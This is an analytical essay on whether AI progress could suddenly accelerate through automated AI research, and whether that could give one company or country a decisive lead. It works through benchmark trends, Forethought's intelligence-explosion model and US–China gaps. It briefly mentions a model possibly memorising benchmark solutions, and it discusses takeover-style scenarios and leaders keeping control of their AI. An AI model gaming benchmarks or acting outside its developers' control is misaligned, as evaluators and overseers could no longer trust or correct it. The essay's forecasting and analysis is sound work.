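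For general capability, the choice of comparison matters most. Anthropic's trend line includes only its own models, which had been behind OpenAI's. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 a month later. A model that scored about 161 in April was therefore a large step for Anthropic but a small one for the industry. In a discussion on Benjamin Todd's newsletter, one participant put Mythos on trend according to a chart on Epoch's scale, but noted that Anthropic's index showed six months of progress in 2.2 months. Another replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data, and that one merely converted the data to include OpenAI and Google. J concerns the best system from any developer, so the smaller step is the relevant one.

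The choice of benchmarks changes the estimate by about a month. When pointestimate replaced a flawed coding test, SWE-bench Verified, with its successor, SWE-bench Pro, and added a few other benchmarks, the estimate rose from one month to two. Mythos Preview did best on SWE-bench Pro, but Anthropic's own analysis suggested that the model might have memorised some of the solutions. The estimate also depends on how models are dated. In pointestimate's trend, other models are dated from the day the public could use them, but Mythos Preview is dated from its announcement, and a later date would shrink its lead.

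### One step or a steeper line?

Mythos Preview jumped above the earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, built at about the same time, stayed on it. The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview is larger than the models Anthropic had trained before. The evidence for this is indirect. Artificial Analysis (2026), an evaluation firm, found that Fable 5 scored seven points above the previous leader on a test of factual knowledge. Among models whose sizes are public, accuracy on that test rises strongly with size, so the firm suggested that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. An increase in size would give a one-off gain, and later models might then improve no faster than before.

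Two or three models are too few to show whether a trend has become steeper. When Anthropic placed the bend in its trend at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. When it moved the bend to Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, mostly because Mythos Preview followed so soon.

METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic included data on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR found that the company had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October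 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The pace rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. Mowshowitz argues that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

He may be too confident. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who think a one-time jump still fits the data. Adding other developers' models also lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. That lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic spent the past year catching up, but too low if its rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the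 evidence METR considered most useful.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the limits of time horizons

Scores on a single benchmark can rise far faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, when the benchmark was released in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

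Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the ECI and Opus 5 scored 161.6. At the trend rate, a gain of 6.6 points takes 5.6 months, and Anthropic released the two models 5.6 months apart. Progress on the index therefore did not accelerate, even though scores on ARC-AGI-3 improved sixty-fold.

The two results are compatible because percentage scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which can make steady progress look like a leap. If the chance of success is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x rises linearly with ability, going from 0.50% to 30.16% raises x by about 4.5. An equal gain in ability would then take the score from 30% to 97%, and a third would add less than three points. The software around the model also affects the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

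METR's time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR lacks tasks long enough to measure the newest models and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. According to Globaia, the horizon had reached about 17 hours by April 2026 and was doubling every 129 days. At that rate, one year of progress would multiply the horizon by about seven, to about 120 hours, and three years of progress would multiply it by about 360, to roughly 6,000 hours, or three working years. METR's current tasks can't reliably distinguish 120 hours from 6,000, so the measurements could miss both a jump and a slowdown.

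### How close has AI come to the test for J?

No single release has come near the two-year gap from the old line that J requires. On the cyber index, the top of Mythos Preview's interval is 13 months, little more than half of that. Mythos Preview's gaps on the general index are smaller.

Whole years have come closer. The table applies the test for J to the ECI record.

| 12 months from | Points gained | Yearly rate over the two years before | Years of progress |
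|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20.0 | about 8 to 9.5 | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| March 2025 | 15.9 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| November 2025 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 2.0 |

The baseline in the first row is estimated from Epoch's 90% acceleration and a pace of about 15 points a year since April 2024. The gain in the last row depends on Fable 5.2's score of 174. If GPT-4 were at 122 instead of 126, that year would count as only 1.7 years of progress. All three results fall short of three years, but the first is close enough that a slightly different baseline or threshold could change that result.

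The baseline no longer includes the low scores of 2023, so the test has become harder to pass. If Fable 5.2 still holds the record on 1 January 2027, the previous two years will have averaged 15.7 points each, and J would require 47 points during 2027. The record rose about 48 points from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2, which took more than three and a half years.

The absence of a jump so far is, by itself, only weak evidence that J is unlikely. If J had a 20% chance each year, three and a half years without one would still be 46% likely. The size of the gaps is better evidence, and it suggests that a trend break alone is unlikely to satisfy J. While research proceeds as it has since 2023, there is little reason to put the probability of J above the 3% a year suggested by the chess record.

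A lasting acceleration is the more likely way to meet the test, but one doubling of the pace would not be enough. If the frontier gained 29 points in 2027, which is the pace METR measured inside Anthropic, that would count as 1.9 years of progress. Another 29 points in 2028 would count as only 1.2 years, because the baseline would by then include the faster progress of 2027. The pace would have to roughly triple within a year or keep rising steeply each year.

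## How likely is automated AI research to cause a sudden acceleration?

The most plausible way for the pace of AI progress to triple within a year is for AI to take over AI research. Researchers now improve AI partly by using more computing power and partly by improving its software (algorithms, training data and the tools around a model). If AI systems could do the software work, a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. These AI researchers would find improvements sooner, and better software would let the same chips run more of them and make them more capable. A company can use better software almost at once,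 whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture.

Acceleration is hard to sustain because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the AI workforce would probably grow fast enough to outweigh this rising difficulty. Progress would then keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion.

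### Davidson and Houlden's model

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this argument into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold. Computing power then stays constant, so all further progress comes from software.

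Let S be the level of software, L the research labour and C the computing power available for experiments. The law of motion, which gives the speed at which software improves, is

improvement in S per month = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

research input: R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

research labour: L = d × S

The constants a, b, c and d only set the starting pace. The exponents do the rest:

- α is the weight of labour relative to computing power. At the median value of 0.5, four times the labour with the same chips gives twice the research input.
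- λ reflects duplicated effort among researchers working in parallel. At 0.6, twice the research input gives about 1.5 times the output.
- β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Its median is 0.25.

Software "doubles" when it improves by as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Because labour grows in step with software, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). The larger workforce contributes λα = 0.3 to that exponent, and the rising difficulty takes away 0.25. The returns to software research, r, are the ratio of the two, λα/β, or 1.2 at these values. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1 it takes more. With p standing for λα, the updating rule is

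next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

With a constant r above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Forethought's model prevents this by capping software at the best performance possible on the available chips. After each doubling, the model lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero at the cap. Even a run that starts by accelerating must therefore slow down later.

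| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An order of magnitude here is a tenfold gain in training efficiency. Effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought counts each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress.

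### Running the model by hand

To convert doublings into years of AI progress, Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that it accounts for half of AI progress, with computing power supplying the other half. One year of software progress is therefore four doublings, and one year of overall AI progress from software alone takes eight. Three years of AI progress take 24 doublings, and ten years take 80. The median ceiling is 88 doublings away.

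With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes three-eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. If r starts at 1.2, the exponent in the updating rule is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. The second doubling takes 2^−0.05 = 0.966 times as long, or 11.0 days. Then r falls by 1.2/88 to 1.186, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days. If r starts at 0.6, the exponent is +0.2 and the second doubling takes 13.1 days. The table continues these runs and adds one in which r starts at 2.4, keeping the other inputs at their medians.

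| | r starts at 0.6 | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling 1 | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| Doubling 2 | 13.1 days | 11.0 days | 10.1 days |
| Doubling 3 | 15.1 days | 10.7 days | 9.0 days |
| Doubling 4 | 17.5 days | 10.3 days | 8.0 days |
| Doubling 5 | 20.4 days | 10.1 days | 7.1 days |
| AI progress in the first 12 months | 1.5 years | 4.4 years | 10.3 years |
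| Initial speed-up needed for three years of progress in 12 months | 98 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

In the middle run, progress accelerates for only about 15 doublings and never gets more than a third faster than at the start. A steady eight-fold pace would give 4.0 years of AI progress in 12 months, so the feedback loop adds less than half a year. Near the median, the result depends mostly on the initial speed-up, but the loop matters much more when r is high. When r is 0.6, software progress falls below its old pace after about 15 months.

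Forethought ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above (a Monte Carlo simulation). In 57% of the runs, software alone delivered at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% at least ten. Forethought rounds these to 60% and 20% because it doesn't think the inputs justify more precision. It also puts the chance that r starts above 1 at about 60%. The two 60% figures describe different events, since a run with r at 0.9 still makes three years of progress in 12 months if the initial speed-up is about 11.

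The 60% needs adjusting to give the probability of J given automated research, because Forethought counts years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Progress has been roughly 90% faster since then, so three years at the newer pace equals nearly six of Forethought's years. The probability of that much progress lies between the model's 57% and 18% results. New chips would add some progress that the model leaves out. Adjusted for both, the model's results suggest a probability of roughly 40% for J once AI has fully automated AI research.

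### How much of the model is guesswork?

Forethought reached its median for r in six steps:

1. In data on image recognition, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. This gives r = 1.4.
2. More efficient training also produces more capable models, which Forethought counts as doubling the benefit. This raises r to 2.8.
3. Improvements made after the main training run raise it to about 4.
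4. Computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, which lowers it to about 3.
5. Researchers would no longer have ever larger machines for which to find new algorithms, which lowers it to 1.7.
6. By 2030 researchers will have used up some of the easier improvements, which lowers it to 1.2.

Only the first step estimates r directly, and that estimate is based on a different kind of AI. For step 2, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Forethought chose 2. With 1.7, the final r would be about 1.0, which is the dividing line.

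More recent estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, offer some support, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise ten-fold within about 18 months. But the data are limited and come from a period when computing power was growing quickly.

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests largely on opinion. Five AI researchers cited by Forethought gave estimates ranging from 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole, with a geometric mean of 5, which Forethought converts to 10 for software. The model's equation gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Forethought chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

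The weakest input to Forethought's estimate is the limit on how efficient AI software can become. Forethought estimates that training the first fully automated researcher might take 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. It then guesses that the best possible software could be a further four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning, for instance by using better data or letting AI systems share what they learn directly. The largest gain it cites from Epoch's historical data was two orders of magnitude in three years, for the language model GPT-2.

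Sceptics also point out that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep productivity growing steadily. Forethought's model already allows for this through β, so the objection amounts to a claim that β is larger than Forethought thinks. Weaker AI systems may also use up the easy improvements before full automation arrives. Forethought tested a version in which automation builds up over five years. Because that version starts earlier, it also starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. The chance of three years of progress within one barely changed, at 59%, and the chance of ten years of progress within one rose to 32%.

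The model's smooth curves also leave out extreme outcomes, and Forethought accepts that its results therefore understate the chances of both very large and very small accelerations. AI researchers might discover an entirely new way to build AI, and Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year would require such a discovery. The present approach might also stop working soon after automation.

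### Can AI labour make up for scarce chips?

The most serious objection is that a 900-fold increase in labour doesn't provide any more chips for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

Forethought's equation treats labour and chips as partly interchangeable. With α at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the research input, however scarce chips become. But if every useful idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers will soon have to wait for chips. Forethought reports that the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. By Forethought's conversion, that is about one year of AI progress,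 far too little for J.

The data do not settle whether AI labour could make up for limited computing power. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe their findings as inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence rules out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but not if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers said that having only a tenth of their computing power would slow them by only 40%, which suggests that they could work around much of the shortage. However, millions of AI researchers sharing today's chips would each face a much larger cut than the one those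 interviews considered.

Some algorithms may also be useful only on bigger machines. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for capability, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

usual assumption: capability = A × T

scale-dependent algorithms: capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, both formulas give 10,000. If automated researchers then raise A to 10,000 while T stays the same, the first formula gives 1,000,000 and the second still gives 10,000. The second formula is an extreme case, but it shows how a laboratory with highly capable automated researchers could make little progress until it gets more chips. Forethought's step 5 partly allows for this effect.

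Training time is another constraint. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more, yet in the simulated run above with r at 2.4, software at its fastest doubles every five hours. Forethought tested a version in which the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, and the chance of three years of progress within one year stayed at 57%, but in that version training time can shrink indefinitely. If training, testing and deploying a new model always took at least a month, the fastest simulated runs would be impossible. Developers could avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

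A few tasks that AI can't do could also hold up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the compute, reducing one process's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, so the result is a brief spurt. However, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere in the economy lead to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. That model also includes hardware research and investment funded by a growing economy, so its result is weak evidence about whether software alone could produce a jump within 12 months.

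These obstacles deserve more weight than they get in Forethought's main result. The 57% comes entirely from a model in which labour can always make up for missing chips, although at a diminishing rate. A forecaster who sees a one-in-three chance that experiments stop the loop early should lower the 40% estimate for J to about 27%.

### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Forethought's model begins after full automation, but the loop could become self-sustaining earlier. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

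(growth in algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth in research effort) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, meaning that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the ECI. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

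To see how close AI has come, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated in early 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if the whole gain came from those 16 points, it would be ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The loop would have needed a twelve-fold gain over the same 16 points. The paper treats four-fold as an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the newest models may add more per point than older ones.

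The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure. The same paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows ten-fold a year when improvements at every stage of development are counted. That estimate makes the first quantity ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and lowers the threshold to 7%. The four-fold gain would then be enough, but a two-fold gain, worth 4% per point, would not. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore can't rule out that the loop already sustains itself, although the inputs the paper uses suggest that it doesn't.

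Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures come from the company itself, and they measure how much of the work is automated rather than how much faster it goes. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come from automating the last and hardest tasks. AI still has trouble with some of these. For example, GPT-6 fails research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

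The strongest sign of acceleration so far is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of that acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). On a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or 1.7. If software supplies half of all progress, AI must be making software advance 2.4 times as fast, which is above Forethought's lowest speed-up for *full* automation. This makes the low end of Forethought's range look too cautious, but the estimate covers only one company and depends on METR's 80% guess.

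Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would start an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Agreement among people with such different positions is some evidence for this conclusion. But the paper does not add an independent estimate of r, because Davidson co-wrote it as well as both Forethought reports and the explosive-growth model.

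Progress may also accelerate in some fields long before it does in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect faster gains in work that a computer can check than in work that needs judgement or real-world data. Because the ECI leans toward checkable work, such an acceleration could pass the test for J while changing the rest of the economy much less.

### When might AI research be automated?

Forethought's 60% applies only if AI fully automates AI research. Forecasts of when that will happen use different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls a system an "automated coder" once a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" comes later, when a company would choose AI researchers working alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Forethought's starting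 point probably lies between the two, because 30 fast copies of an average researcher may still lack the best researcher's judgement.

AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates repeatedly. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected a smaller boost from partly automated research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and he had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He had also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder must handle, from three years of human work to one.

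Having to choose a task length was a weakness of the method, because nobody knows what time horizon is long enough, or whether any is. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It extrapolates the speed-up minus one. For example, if engineers now work twice as fast, that quantity is one. If it doubles every six months, it will reach eight after 18 months, and engineers will work nine times as fast. Forecasters still have to decide how large a speed-up counts as full automation.

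Kokotajlo then gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the 2027 probability not far below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

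Other forecasts point to roughly the same years. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. An AI that can finish such projects can't necessarily run a laboratory, and someone may still have to choose the projects.

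The dates deserve less confidence than their agreement suggests. Most of these forecasters rely on the same few measurements from METR and the AI companies, and one new report moved several of them at once. Many of the forecasts also assume that nobody intervenes, but local opposition alone led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. For J to happen by the end of 2031, full automation would have to arrive by about the end of 2030. A 50% chance of that is a cautious reading of the current forecasts, and 80% is closer to what the AI Futures Project's authors seem to believe. Combined with the 27% above, these give

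cautious: 0.50 × 0.27 ≈ 14%

confident: 0.80 × 0.27 ≈ 22%

Both leave out jumps that happen before full automation or for other reasons. In an August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. They all answered before any of the 2026 evidence on research automation appeared.

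## When would a jump give one developer or country a decisive lead?

Leads in AI are currently short. Epoch AI measured how long each record-setting model stayed at the top of the ECI. GPT-4 held the record longest, for 352 days from March 2023, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 98 days. The 17 models that led between GPT-4 and June 2026 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. To pass the test for L at the ordinary pace of progress, a model would have to start about 18 months ahead of its best rival, so that it was still 12 months ahead half a year later.

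Counting models understates how long a company stays in front, because companies often break their own records. Epoch AI's dates imply that OpenAI led from September 2024 to November 2025 except for about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead. But a company can lead for a long time by a small margin. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 had 147.1. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the gap is two and a half months.

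OpenAI's margin was much larger in December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released nine days later, scored 133.1, roughly a year behind at the pace of the previous two years. By late February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 141.8, closing most of the gap in ten weeks. This episode matters for L because it began the 12 months that came closest to passing the test for J. The reasoning method behind the jump spread quickly to other developers.

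Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also close behind. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the years before. Epoch counts an open model as caught up once the difference is no longer statistically significant. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release everything they have.

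### How far ahead is the United States?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI earlier found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. More recent estimates depend on which tests are used. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, but on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, it was only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because the centre chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public.

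Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. But a percentage difference in scores doesn't show how many months ahead a model is. On the ECI, 2.7% of a score of 161 would be 4.3 points, or nearly four months of progress, but on a scale with a different zero the same percentage would represent a different amount of time.

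In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) measures the gap between American and Chinese models in two ways. The first is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, this was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The second is how long Chinese developers will take to match the best American model. For Mythos Preview, the trends of two Chinese companies gave 8.6 and 8.8 months. The second measure is the capability lead, and it requires a forecast. The two measures agree if both countries improve at the same steady pace, but not if the leader speeds up.

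The gap also varies by subject. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier in cybersecurity, although it was competitive on many coding tests.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could grow to nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The same article cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months that predates Claude Fable 5.2. Six to nine months is a reasonable range for the lag at the end of 2026.

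### Multiplying a time lead by a speed-up

A short time lead can become a large gap in capability if progress accelerates. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does three months later. The gap between them is always whatever the leader achieved in the past three months. At the ordinary pace, that is three months of progress. If the leader automates its research and moves ten times as fast, it is 30 months of ordinary progress:

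gap in ordinary progress = time lead × speed-up

The follower still needs only three months to match the leader's current system, but by then the leader has made another 30 months' worth of ordinary progress. The table gives the gap, in months of ordinary progress, for other leads and speed-ups. The speed-up applies to AI progress as a whole, so if chips stay fixed and software normally accounts for half of all progress, a tenfold speed-up requires software to advance 20 times as fast as usual.

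| Time lead | 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time at the top of the ECI) | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| Three months | 9 | 15 | 30 |
| Seven months (roughly the US lead over China) | 21 | 35 | 70 |

L requires a gap of at least 12 months. A jump that only just meets J triples the pace. At that pace, a company with a three-month lead falls short of L, but the United States meets it against China. A jump is therefore more likely to give a decisive lead to a country than to a company.

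The gap must also last for six months. With a three-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, the gap passes 12 months of progress one month after the acceleration begins. When the leader returns to the ordinary pace, the follower is still in its own fast period, so the gap drops below 12 months two months later. The leader's fast period must therefore last at least five months, long enough for more than four years of progress.

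Some software intelligence explosions would end sooner. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls it fairly plausible that such an explosion would slow down after about three orders of magnitude, or about three years of progress by Forethought's count. That much progress would take 3.6 months at ten times the ordinary pace. A company with a three-month lead would stay a year ahead for only 4.6 months and fail the test. A country with a seven-month lead would stay a year ahead for more than nine months.

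### Leaks, pauses and secrecy

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes several ways that followers learn from leaders, including distillation, methods that American companies have already proven, cheaper access to the same training material, espionage and ordinary conversation. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind with this help and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

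A rough calculation gives a similar answer. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of log₁₀(16) = 1.2 years, or about 14 months. The close match is partly luck, since no American company controls all of those chips.

If the follower also speeds up while it is catching up, the formula becomes

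gap = time lead × leader's speed ÷ follower's speed

If leaked ideas and departing employees let the follower move at twice the ordinary pace while the leader moves at ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month lead produces a gap of 15 months instead of 30. If the follower moves at two and a half times the ordinary pace, the gap is 12 months. Stealing the model would close the gap even faster. A thief with a month-old copy would be only ten months of ordinary progress behind, but would need enough chips to run it.

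A leader that is moving quickly loses much of its lead if it pauses. Stopping research for one of the three months cuts its gap from 30 months to 20, and stopping for two cuts it to 10, which fails the test. If the leader only delays a release, its research continues and rivals have no new model to copy. In ChinaTalk's example, copying gains Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months. The Chinese developers then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change.

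A leader that keeps its best system for internal use benefits from the secrecy and can devote more of its chips to research. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Six weeks at ten times the ordinary pace of progress would equal about 14 months at the ordinary pace.

Computing power matters even more once both sides have automated their research. In Forethought's equation, chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. With equally good software, a developer with 16 times the chips would have 16 times the research input, and its software would improve 5.3 times as fast (16^0.6). The gap would keep growing even after the follower had automated its research. A company with twice the chips of another would improve its software only 1.5 times as fast.

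### Why some expect the first to win everything

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making body at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could create one. Aschenbrenner argues that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. In Amadori and colleagues' account of his view, the leader could then use superhuman hacking, vast numbers of drones and much better missile defence to disarm even a nuclear power without heavy losses. They also quote Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

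A developer or country with a large lead on a benchmark would have a decisive lead only if it could turn its research ability into working weapons or industrial output before its rivals caught up or intervened. It would also have to keep control of its own AI systems.

Davidson and colleagues think the concentration of power depends on which parts of AI development have to speed up. If better software is enough, power could end up with one country or even one company, most likely in the United States, which has most of the chips and leading developers. If progress also requires better chips, influence spreads to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are essential to the supply chain. If it requires many more chip factories, power spreads further, to countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. They put the chance of accelerating progress at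 about 50% for software alone, the case most favourable to a single winner, compared with about 75% with chip technology added and 90% with chip production added. These estimates ignore human obstacles such as regulation.

### Why a large gap might not be decisive

Imitation has so far kept any company from pulling away, despite predictions of a permanent lead. Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google both led the ECI at times between January 2025 and June 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of the top score. These results don't refute the prediction, which concerns later models. Automated research could make imitation harder by reducing the number of ideas that leave with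 employees.

Physical production takes longer than software development. Davidson and colleagues estimate that manufacturers need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist, and new chip factories take years to build. A laboratory could design a missile interceptor in an afternoon and still wait years for enough of them to be built. AI might shorten these delays, but mostly after the first jump.

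Rivals would also respond. A government that saw a competitor nearing dominance could steal its model, restrict exports of essential equipment, sabotage data centres or threaten war. Aschenbrenner warns of last-ditch military attempts at sabotage, so he would offer China a deal once an American victory became clear. The leading company's own government might also take control of it. These responses are less likely if nobody outside the laboratory knows about the jump.

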